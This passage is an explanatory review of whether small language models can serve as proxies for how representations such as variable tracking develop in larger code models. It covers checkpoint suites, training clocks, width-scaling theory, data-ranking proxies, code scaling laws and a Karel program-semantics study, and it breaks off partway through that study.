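# Smaller Language Models as Proxies for How Representations Develop in Larger Code Models

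## What is being inferred, and why small models are used

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions on large amounts of text. A code model is a language model trained wholly or mostly on source code, or a general language model that researchers study on code. Programmers use these models to complete, write and repair software.

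A code model that completes a function correctly must have some internal way to track what the function's variables hold, which it learns during training without anyone designing it. Researchers who want to know how this happens usually study a small model, the proxy model, instead of the larger one they want to draw a conclusion about, the target model. Whether the substitution works depends on which findings they hope to apply to the target model and on how similar the two training runs were.

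### What it means for a code representation to develop

A model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes some property of the input. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can give each one the same program as input and see how the activations change over training.

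Take four lines of Python, the last ending in an unfinished comment:

```python
a = 3
b = a
a = 5
print(b)  # prints
```

The right continuation is 3, because `b` took the value that `a` had on the second line, and the later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`. A barely trained model might predict an arbitrary digit, and a model that copies the most recent number would answer 5. To answer reliably across many similar programs with different names and numbers, a model needs activations that link a variable to its value, here `b` to 3. This representation develops during training if early checkpoints lack it and later ones have it. A full account would also cover what came before it (perhaps the copying habit), which layers carry it, and the steps by which the model computes it. Researchers also probe fully trained code models for similar properties, such as whether a variable serves as a counter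 or a running total.

Studies in this literature often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property out of a model's activations. In this example, a researcher would collect thousands of similar programs, record the activations at the final `b`, and train the probe to predict the value. A good score on unseen programs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. For instance, one component might link `print(b)` back to `b = a`, and another might link `b = a` back to `a = 3`.

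Probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without that decision. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on several checkpoints or models, so researchers can check whether a feature at step 10,000 is still there at step 100,000. Effective rank is a cruder measure that gives the number of directions over which a set of activations spreads.

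### Why researchers do not simply study the large model

To find out what causes a representation, a researcher has to change something and train again. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) did this with grammatical gender. It retrained models on the last 7 or 21 percent of their training data, with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured the effect on bias. For the program above, the equivalent would be to remove reassignments from the training data and see whether the model still learns to answer 3. A full training run took 1,030 GPU-hours for the 160-million-parameter model and 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model, so one full run of the large model takes as much compute as about seventy of the small one. The paper estimates that repeating the work with 25 random seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars.

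Analyzing a large model also takes a lot of storage and compute, even when its training checkpoints are public. At two bytes a parameter, the 154 public checkpoints of the 12B Pythia model fill about 3.7 terabytes, against 49 gigabytes for the 160M model. Training one probe for each layer of each checkpoint takes 5,544 probes for the larger model and 1,848 for the smaller, for every property studied. So researchers analyze only some of the checkpoints, or do most of the work on smaller models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits crosscoders to 32 checkpoints per model, focusing on the 1B Pythia model and using the 6.9B one as a check. Models can also be too small to be useful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out Pythia models below 410M because they perform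 too poorly.

The worst constraint for code models is that few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared what developers of popular code models had released. It listed intermediate checkpoints for the paper's own model, OpenCoder, and for Crystal, but none for StarCoder2, Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder or three other families.

Most of the additions since then are general models. OLMo 3 has checkpoints from each of its three training stages, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps its major intermediate checkpoints in the same repositories as the final models. The notable new dedicated code model is IQuest-Coder-V1, in sizes from 7B to 40B. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) advertises a "complete white-box chain of checkpoints", but the models it lists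 come from the ends of training stages. According to its description of the pipeline, the earliest comes after pretraining, a further phase on high-quality code, and a first round of training on reasoning and agent data, by which point much of the development one would want to observe has already happened. Anyone who wants to follow a code model through pretraining therefore turns first to OpenCoder or Crystal, or runs code through a general suite.

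Strictly, a checkpoint suite is a family of models of several sizes released with their checkpoints. Crystal has only one size, but it belongs in the comparison because few training runs include this much code.

| | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Code in the data | Public checkpoints | What else differs between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, 70M to 12B | 300 billion each | a minor part of a mostly English collection | 154 per model | learning rate |
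| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B, and a 1B | 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion for the three larger | about 2% | thousands | batch size, learning rate, token total; attention design at 32B |
| Crystal | 7B | about 1.4 trillion | 5%, then 63% | 136 or 152 (its paper gives both) | one size only |
| OpenCoder | 1.5B, 8B | 2 and 2.5 trillion | about 90% raw code | from step 1,000 to the end of both runs | data, context length, tokens per step |

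Pythia offers the cleanest comparison between sizes because the research group EleutherAI trained all eight models on the same text in the same order. It did this twice, once on the full collection and once with near-duplicates removed. But code is only a small part of that text, and 300 billion training tokens is few by later standards. Huang and colleagues report 23.5 trillion for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

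OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to current practice, but its training is less straightforward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 83 billion tokens of code in a mix of 3.9 trillion. Each finished model is an average of several runs over the last stretch of training, so it is not the last point on any single training path.

Crystal was trained on plenty of code, but the share of code changed during training. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CRYSTAL*, trained the model first on 345 billion tokens that were 95 percent natural language, then on 927 billion that were 63 percent code, and finally on 100 billion that were mostly Python and web code. Its score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, rose from 7.4 to 23.9 percent over the second phase. If a representation of variables appears late in Crystal's training, the data schedule alone may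 explain why.

That leaves OpenCoder as the natural choice for comparing two sizes of real code model, but its 1.5B and 8B models differ in more than size. The 8B model trained on code-related web pages that were not ready in time for the 1.5B model, and its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is twice as long. According to the notes for the OpenCoder 1.5B checkpoints, pretraining continued to step 484,865, but the final model branches off from step 373,000, so the later pretraining checkpoints are not earlier versions of the final model.

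### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a small model to a large one is short:

1. The proxy model shows pattern P.
2. The proxy and the target share the relevant causes of P.
3. So the target shows P.

The first premise is mostly a matter of measurement, but it can fail outright. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 training steps, Pythia models with at least 2.8B parameters began to do better on arithmetic problems whose terms were common in the training data. By the end of training, with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare terms was 75.6 points for the 12B model and 8.6 for the 160M model. A researcher with only the 160M model would have found almost no pattern to extrapolate to larger models.

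The inference depends mostly on the second premise. The two models differ in size by design, so the premise requires either that size does not affect P or that its effect is regular enough to correct for. Size also rarely varies alone. Even in Pythia, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, so a difference between those two models could come from size or from learning rate.

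Often nobody outside the developer can check the second premise, because the target's training data are secret. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the pretraining documentation of 41 releases. Of the 27 with open weights but limited access to the materials behind them, none met the criteria for training code, replicable data, or a breakdown of the data by domain, where one would look for the share of code. The audit excluded specialised models, so it applies to general models that people study on code. It also did not score the release of checkpoints. For dedicated code models, *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that only two of the fifty best performers on the EvalPlus coding benchmark had open training data, both versions of StarCoder2.

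### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a small model develops like a large one can mean at least four things. Each needs different evidence, and a writer can easily establish one but claim another.

The weakest claim is that the proxy and the target go through the same stages in the same order. For example, if the proxy first predicts a digit, then copies the latest number, then follows assignments, the target does so in that order too. The claim can hold even if one model takes far longer than the other.

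A claim about timing also requires both models to arrive at the same time. The usual marker is the emergence point, the first checkpoint at which a model passes a stated score on a task. This point depends on the score chosen and how often the developers saved checkpoints. Whether two models reach it at the same time also depends on how training time is measured.

The claim that both models use the same algorithm is stronger still. Two models could start answering 3 at the same checkpoint using different methods. One might follow `b` back to `a` and then to 3, while the other might ignore any number that appears after `b` was set. Their scores on the four-line program would be identical. To tell the methods apart, researchers would need to test the models on new programs where the methods give different answers, or examine the models' circuits.

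The strongest claim is that the representation is in the same layer, or lies along the same direction in activation space. This cannot be literally true of models of different sizes. Pythia 160M has 12 layers with 768 activations per token in each, while Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 5,120. Comparing locations therefore requires some mapping between the models, such as a fitted map, a crosscoder, or a convention that treats layer 6 of 12 as equivalent to layer 18 of 36. Even the convention is awkward, because a larger model can have fewer layers. Pythia 1B has 16, compared with 24 in Pythia 410M.

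"Strength" here means how much has to match. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, since two models might well share an algorithm but acquire it at very different times.

### Training clocks

A training clock is the quantity by which a researcher lines up two training runs: steps, tokens, tokens per parameter, or loss (the average error in predicting the next token). The choice can change the answer completely. Every Pythia model processes 2,097,152 tokens per step, so by step 1,000 each has seen about 2.1 billion. Dividing by model size gives:

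| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen at step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at step 1,000, by nominal size | 13.1 | 0.175 |
| The same, leaving out embedding parameters | 24.7 | 0.185 |
| Tokens per parameter at the end of training, by nominal size | 1,874 | 25 |

The third row excludes the parameters that convert tokens into activations and back, as Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses. These make up nearly half of the 160M model's parameters, so excluding them raises the size ratio between the two models from 75 to 133.

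Suppose both models begin to answer 3 at step 1,000. They developed at the same rate if we measure by steps or tokens, but the large model was 75 times quicker if we measure by tokens per parameter. As the last row of the table shows, the 12B model finishes training at 25 tokens per parameter, which the 160M model reaches at about step 1,900 of 143,000. By this measure, the large model's whole run corresponds to the first 1.3 percent of the small model's, which has only twelve checkpoints, and nearly all of the small model's training has no counterpart in the large model's.

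The problem also appears, in a milder form, in the OpenCoder pair of code models. According to the notes with the OpenCoder 8B checkpoints, each step of the 1.5B run used 4.2 million tokens and each step of the 8B run used 8.4 million, so at equal steps the larger model has trained on twice as many tokens. Measured by tokens per parameter, the end of the 8B pretraining run at step 300,000 matches step 112,500 of the 1.5B run, so the two runs still overlap widely on that measure.

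Loss seems a more natural measure of training progress, since it tracks what a model can do rather than what data it was given. But it has to be measured on the same test text for both models. Tao and colleagues point out that code is more predictable per token than prose, so Crystal's training loss drops once the share of code goes up. That drop does not mean that the model suddenly improved. Whichever measure is used, an intermediate checkpoint is not equivalent to a small model that has finished training. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that intermediate checkpoints lag behind models given a complete run on the same number of tokens.

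The best way to match checkpoints across model sizes depends on the question. Matching by training step suits questions about exposure to data, because two Pythia models at the same step have trained on exactly the same text. Matching by tokens per parameter suits questions about how far a model has progressed relative to its capacity. The order in which representations develop mostly doesn't depend on this choice, which is one reason to expect order to carry over between sizes more readily than timing.

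### Why small models cannot vouch for themselves

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow a framework from the social sciences to sort out what can go wrong. They treat a research question as one about the effect of a change in a training recipe. The recipe, ψ, covers everything controllable: architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds. For a change *a* and an outcome *y*, the effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

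τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

Removing reassignments from the training data would be a change *a*, and accuracy on the four-line program would be an outcome *y*. A proxy experiment measures the effect of *a* on *y* under a scaled-down recipe ψ′. Four kinds of validity are relevant to such an experiment.

An estimate has statistical validity if it is reliable despite coming from a finite, noisy sample. It has internal validity if it reflects a causal effect and not only an association. It has external validity if the effect found under ψ′ also holds under ψ, the recipe of interest. It has construct validity if the change and the outcome, as measured, capture what the question was about.

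König and colleagues rate proxy models well on the first two because small runs take little enough compute to repeat and a controlled experiment isolates the cause. That rating is too favorable for much of the work on public checkpoints, which includes neither interventions nor repeated runs. Pythia offers one run per size on each version of its data, so a gap of a few thousand steps between the emergence points of two sizes could be seed noise. A study that compares OpenCoder 1.5B with OpenCoder 8B and attributes the difference to size also has a problem with internal validity, because the models' training data differ too. Such studies resemble what König and colleagues call the observational approach, whose main weakness is confounding.

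They also hold that using a proxy model seldom threatens construct validity by itself, since the researcher can still measure the original outcome. This is often impossible with code. A 160M model cannot write working programs of any significant length, so the researcher substitutes a task it can do, such as predicting the value after `# prints`, and this easier task may measure a different construct.

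More small experiments do not help with external validity. If Pythia models at 70M, 160M, 410M and 1B all acquire value tracking in the same order, the order might hold at every size, or it might hold up to 1B and break at 3B. The result fits both hypotheses equally well, and another run at 200M would not distinguish them. König and colleagues conclude that predictability across scale "has to be verified by conducting additional experiments at a larger scale." The problem is worst for behaviours that appear only above some size, like the term-frequency effect in Pythia, because there is nothing in the small models to extrapolate from.

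A purely developmental claim, such as that large models pass through the same stages as small ones, can be tested with checkpoints from a large model's training, and a few from well-chosen points may be enough. It doesn't require retraining a large model, as a claim about the effect of different training data would. The test does depend on which checkpoints developers release. Among OpenCoder, Crystal and IQuest-Coder-V1, the largest model with checkpoints from within pretraining has 8 billion parameters.

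Beyond that point, the argument has to rely on theory or on a record of earlier extrapolations that someone has checked. König and colleagues consider that record good for the loss at the end of pretraining, but do not assume it is equally good for other quantities.

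## Small training runs as predictors of large ones

König and colleagues give the example of a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. Developers also use small runs to choose the data and settings for large ones. Neither use requires the small model to represent anything the way the large one does. Loss is an average over many predictions, and two models can reach the same average with quite different activations. However, there is some theory about when the activations should also match.

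### Why wide networks might learn alike

The width of a layer is the number of activations it computes for each token. It is 768 in Pythia 160M and 5,120 in Pythia 12B. Each activation depends on a weighted sum of the *d* activations in the layer below. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms largely cancel and the sum grows only with √*d*. Initial weights of size about 1/√*d* (a variance of 1/*d*) therefore keep activations the same size at every width.

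Training updates add up instead of cancelling, because the optimiser moves all the weights in directions that work together on the same inputs. Their combined effect therefore grows in proportion to *d*. Under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*d*. Increasing the width from 768 to 5,120 means dividing the learning rate by 6.7.

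Maximal update parametrization (μP) is one such set of rules. According to *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), it is meant to make one training step change a layer's output by the same amount at any width. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) derives the rules from three requirements. As width grows, the inputs to each layer's activation function must stay a constant size at the start of training, and the network's output and internal features must stay a constant size during training.

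These rules are meant to keep features changing during training, however wide the network is. Under some other schemes, the activations of a very wide network hardly change, and the network learns only by recombining the random features it started with. In this case, which theorists call the lazy regime, the network can fit its data without developing representations.

If features change at the same rate at every width, widening a network should bring it closer to a fixed limit, an infinitely wide network that still learns features. Two wide networks trained on the same data would both approximate that limit and so resemble each other, which is the theoretical case for using the smaller one as a proxy for the larger.

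The main practical use of small training runs is choosing a learning rate for large ones. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposed finding a good learning rate on a narrow model and reusing it on a wide one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have validated this on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it up to 10 billion. Those tests show that the best learning rate carries over, which could be true even if the models' representations differed.

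### How long the agreement lasts

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of ordinary width are close to the infinite-width limit. They trained image classifiers and transformers under μP at a range of widths and compared their losses, their predictions on individual test items, and their internal activations. To compare layers of different widths, they used a feature kernel, a table of how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. For transformers they also compared attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on the others.

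All of these became more alike as width increased, but the width needed depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was nearly enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image set, needed about 512. For one pass through Wikitext-103, roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia, transformers needed a width of about 4,000. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones up to some point in training and then fell behind. This point came later for wider networks.

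So a proxy is most trustworthy early in training. Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 times the length of Wikitext-103. If the pattern continues, even a width of 4,000 is too narrow for much of that run, and Pythia 160M is far narrower. In the earlier four-line program, models might well learn to copy the latest number while small and large ones still agree. Following the assignment from `b` back to `a` is harder, and models may learn it only after small and large ones have diverged.

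Training several small models and averaging their outputs does not fix this. Vyas and colleagues found that averaging removes the differences due to random initialisation, but a single wide network still beats an ensemble of narrow ones. In a simplified model and an image classifier, they traced the remaining gap to narrow networks relying more on patterns that they learn slowly, even though the range of learning speeds was nearly the same across widths. The patterns themselves also changed with width, so the narrow network was not simply learning the same things later.

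After substantial training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths no longer behaved alike, but a power law in width still fitted their losses with an R² above 0.99. Accurately predicting a large model's loss from smaller models is therefore poor evidence that they have developed alike.

The result has other limits as a justification for proxies. Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed, whereas developers often train larger models for longer. When they repeated the training data many times, the gaps between models of different widths grew, and they did not test code. The agreement across widths also depends on μP, which Pythia's developers did not use, and Pythia's larger models are mostly deeper as well as wider. Vyas and colleagues suggest that their findings could help explain how particular circuits form in large models, but they did not follow any circuit through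 training.

### Ranking datasets with small models

Much of the experimental work on proxies tests whether they can be used to pick the better of two training datasets. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40M to 760M parameters on each of ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from automatic data-selection methods. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for text. They then checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss on six test sets also gave large models a low loss.

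The losses of the 57M models closely tracked those of the 760M models, with 175 times less training compute. The 40M models, with 370 times less, tracked them well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Agreement on individual examples was less consistent, with strong agreement for the great majority of items in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and weaker agreement in SQuAD. Representations affect how a model handles particular inputs, so these item-by-item comparisons are more relevant here than the averages. None of the six test sets measures performance on code alone.

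The same paper looked at which training examples most affect a given prediction, this time in image classifiers. On ImageNet, influence estimates from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as estimates from the large model itself, with a rank correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so the result mostly shows that the two sets of estimates are similarly weak predictors.

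Rankings can also flip when the training settings change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125M GPT-2 model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of repeated text. At one ordinary learning rate the original version was better, and at a slightly higher one the stricter version was. Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step on validation loss:

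Δℓ ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

Here η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient on the training data, ∇ℓ_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. When η is small, the first term dominates, and the better dataset is the one whose gradient points the same way as the validation gradient. As η grows, the curvature term can reverse the ranking of the datasets.

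Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger target models separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the recipe rankings from proxies of 70M to 125M parameters had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger GPT-2 model. At the lower rates, the correlation was above 0.92. The largest targets had 1 billion parameters, so the test covers only the lower end of the sizes that matter for code models.

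Training proxy models at a very low learning rate is useful for choosing data but probably a bad way to study representations. A model trained at a hundredth of the normal learning rate changes its features much less, which pushes it towards the lazy regime. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only random-feature models, whose internal features never change. A proxy can evidently rank datasets correctly without developing the representations that a researcher wants to understand.

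### Small models are harder to tune

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models seem unreliable largely because researchers don't tune them enough. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data, to models of 4M to 34M parameters and tested it at 268M. At each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and kept the best.

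With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

Good hyperparameter settings are rarer in small models. At 4M parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134M. Four random tries would include at least one good combination about 28 percent of the time at 4M and 73 percent of the time at 134M. Lourie and colleagues also estimate that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter falls to one as models grow.

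This complicates comparisons between sizes in a public checkpoint suite. Pythia has one set of hyperparameters per size, and if the small models are further from their best settings than the large ones, some of the apparent effect of size is due to tuning. A representation that never appears in Pythia 70M might appear in a better-tuned 70M model, but the released checkpoints can't be used to test this. Searching for better settings takes relatively little compute at this scale. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a 1B model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34M or 65,536 at 4M.

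Long extrapolations can be unreliable even when the small models are well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. They diverged mainly because the fits gave different estimates of the irreducible loss, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Small models' losses are so far above this value that they provide little information about it.

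Lourie and colleagues recommend their method only for comparing model designs on fixed training data. Under that condition, they argue, models with equal loss have equal capabilities, and a later section describes a similar pattern in the OPT models. This is probably the best argument for using loss to predict more than loss itself. But equally capable models may still use different mechanisms, since two models can answer 3 in the four-line program by different methods. And if the training data differ, for instance because one model's mix contains more code, Lourie and colleagues do not expect equal loss to mean equal capability.

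### Abilities below the threshold

Small models lack some abilities. If a 160M model cannot follow assignments, it probably has no working circuit for doing so, and a researcher cannot use it to watch that circuit form. A small model's scores may even move in the opposite direction from a larger model's. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1B model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, drifted downwards during training, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved.

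Part of the problem is how researchers score answers. Coding benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt, so a program that fails because of one wrong character scores the same as gibberish. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) compares such scores with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct solution is under the model, divided by the solution's length. The paper uses models trained on 25 datasets and computes decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Guessing would give 50 percent.

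| Benchmark and metric | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, 150M to 1B | Error in predicting a 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 6.1 | 74.3% | 9.2% |
| HumanEval, bits per byte | 25.1 | 95.7% | 7.9% |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 2.0 | 68.3% | 23.6% |
| MBPP, bits per byte | 41.8 | 95.3% | 1.0% |

MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short Python problems. Signal here means the spread of scores between models trained on different data, and noise means how much the score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of a single run.

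These are large improvements on real coding tasks, but it is easy to read too much into them. Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same metric for small and large models, so with bits per byte, the small models predict which large model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions, not which one solves more problems. The 25 datasets also come from DataDecide, a suite that Wang and colleagues criticise for using the same hyperparameters for every dataset. Some rankings might change if the hyperparameters were tuned for each model.

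Koh and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting a large model's benchmark score from a different measurement on a small one. Their method, rBridge, takes a step-by-step solution written by a much stronger model and measures the probability the small model assigns to it. Tokens count for more when the stronger model gave them a higher probability, so that a key step in the reasoning outweighs a formatting choice. They compared 1B and 13B models trained on equal numbers of tokens, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion.

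On HumanEval, the 1B model's pass@1 explained little of the variation in the 13B model's pass@1, with an R² of 0.260. rBridge raised the R² to 0.652, its lowest result on six benchmarks; the others ranged from 0.890 to 0.969. Measuring the probability of the benchmark's reference solution did slightly better on HumanEval, at 0.685, possibly because the reference solution is ordinary code, much like the model's training data. Even the higher figures need some caution, since both models improved during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate.

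Finer metrics can also predict a model's later performance from early in its training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Metrics tailored to each task had an average error of 0.024, compared with 0.059 for predictions from loss and 0.055 for predictions from compute.

So a model's progress can be measured before the model can solve problems. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise found that the losses of small models could track those of large models on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. But a metric can improve smoothly without the mechanism of interest forming.

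Suppose an untrained model gives the correct output of the earlier program, 3, a probability of 1 in 50,000, which is a loss of 15.6 bits. Once the model learns that a digit comes next, the probability rises to about 1 in 10, and the loss falls to 3.3 bits. If it then learns to track `b` and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. About four fifths of the total improvement came before the model tracked any variable. A small model could make all of that smooth early progress and stop improving before it learns to track variables.

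### Checkpoints and finished models

A researcher without a suitable small model might use an early checkpoint of a longer run instead. *EvoLM* tested this by comparing 1B models trained for exactly 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run. Each model received the same brief fine-tuning on example problems before the mathematics tests.

At 40 billion tokens, the finished model and the checkpoint had almost the same average accuracy on general language tests, at 49.4 and 49.1 percent. But on the easiest level of the MATH benchmark, the finished model solved 18.0 percent of problems in at least one of sixteen attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.4 percent. The paper attributes this gap mainly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards the end of training and which was still high at the checkpoint. Lourie and colleagues'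 results also suggest that the schedule matters, since lowering the learning rate over each run cut their scaling law's test error by 98 percent.

Intermediate checkpoints are still the right choice for following one model through training, since they are its actual earlier states. They are harder to interpret when comparing models of different sizes. If a researcher matches the final Pythia 12B checkpoint to one from Pythia 160M by tokens per parameter, the larger model's learning rate has finished decaying, while the smaller model still has 141,000 training steps left. If a probe reads variable values better from the larger model, the cause could be its size or its later position in the learning rate schedule.

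### Scaling laws for code

Almost all the results so far come from ordinary text. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of 0.2B to 3.8B parameters on OpenCoder's collection of source code. They fitted the losses with the standard Chinchilla formula, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

L(*N*, *D*) = 0.2193 + 534.374/*N*^0.4853 + 76.0743/*D*^0.2983

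They also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. To test both formulas, they trained three more models with a larger compute budget. The budget was the same for all three but was split differently between parameters and tokens.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
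|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37B | 127B | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27B | 341B | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34B | 567B | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

Both formulas correctly predicted that loss would be lowest at 150 tokens per parameter, far above the 20 usually recommended for text, and Farseer's prediction at that ratio was off by only about 0.1 percent. So code loss is predictable, at least over this short range. But both formulas put the other two models in the wrong order. Those models' losses differ by less than 1 percent, so even a small prediction error can reverse their order.

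The formulas also differ on the lowest loss a code model can reach. The Chinchilla fit puts it at about 0.22, while the Farseer fit has no such floor. The data are not yet enough to choose between them, for much the same reason that Lourie and colleagues could not determine the irreducible loss from small models.

A proxy trained on code at 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio in the experiments of Khaddaj and Wang, therefore has less data than is optimal for code. The optimal ratio also rises with the compute budget, so a small and a large code model each trained optimally for their budgets will have different ratios.

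Luo and colleagues then repeated all 117 runs with two mixtures of code and prose. Adding prose lowered the loss on code when compute was scarce and raised it when compute was plentiful. A researcher working only with small runs would wrongly conclude that prose helps large models learn code, and might look for shared representations to explain a benefit that disappears at larger scale.

Programming languages also scale differently. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models on one language each, covering seven languages, ten model sizes up to 3.1B parameters and six amounts of data. Models trained on Python improved fastest with both size and data, while those trained on Rust improved notably more slowly. The estimated floor on loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript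 and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to Python's looser rules and more varied style, compared with the strict types and syntax of languages like C# and Rust.

Judging by loss, a small model is a worse proxy for a large one in Python than in Rust, because there is more left for the large model to learn. Much research on code models, including the two benchmarks above, uses Python, so it may be relying on proxies where they are weakest. But a language with a smaller gap in loss could still have a large gap in a particular representation. For example, Rust's explicit type annotations may make the next token easier to predict without making it easier to work out what a variable holds.

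The mix of languages in the training data also affects loss. Yang and colleagues trained models either on 64 billion tokens of one language repeated twice, or on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. Adding a second language helped in most cases, and Java gained the most. Python was the exception, and its loss rose slightly with every second language except Java. Part of the benefit for the other languages may come from replacing repeated data with new data. Still, a proxy trained only on Python differs from a target trained on many languages in more than size, even if both have seen the same Python data.

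## Small models trained from scratch on programs and algorithms

Some researchers generate simple programs and train a small model on them from random weights. They know the correct state of every program after every line, so they can compare it with the model's activations to check whether the model tracks variables, which the loss doesn't show. They also choose the training data, which they can't do with a public checkpoint suite, and can save as many checkpoints as they like.

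### A robot on a grid

The founding study for code is Jin and Rinard's (2024) *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. It uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Their version has only five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. It has no variables, loops or conditionals, so each operation produces exactly one new state. If the robot faces north on open ground, the program "move, turn right, move" takes it one square north, turns it to face east, then takes it one square east.

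Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five random 8×8 grids. Each training example contains the five grids before and after the program runs, followed by the program, but omits the states in between. They trained a 350M model with the CodeGen architecture on about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the data. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of unseen sets of grids.

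Keeping track of where the robot is after each operation would help the model write a correct program. To test whether the model did this, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote each operation, repeating this every 4,000 training steps, and averaged them over the layers. They then trained probes on these averages to predict the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They call the geometric mean of the three accuracies the semantic content.

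The model's training had three phases. In the first half, which the paper calls babbling, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10 percent were correct. In the next quarter, syntax acquisition, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25 percent. In the last quarter, semantics acquisition, accuracy rose to over 90 percent.

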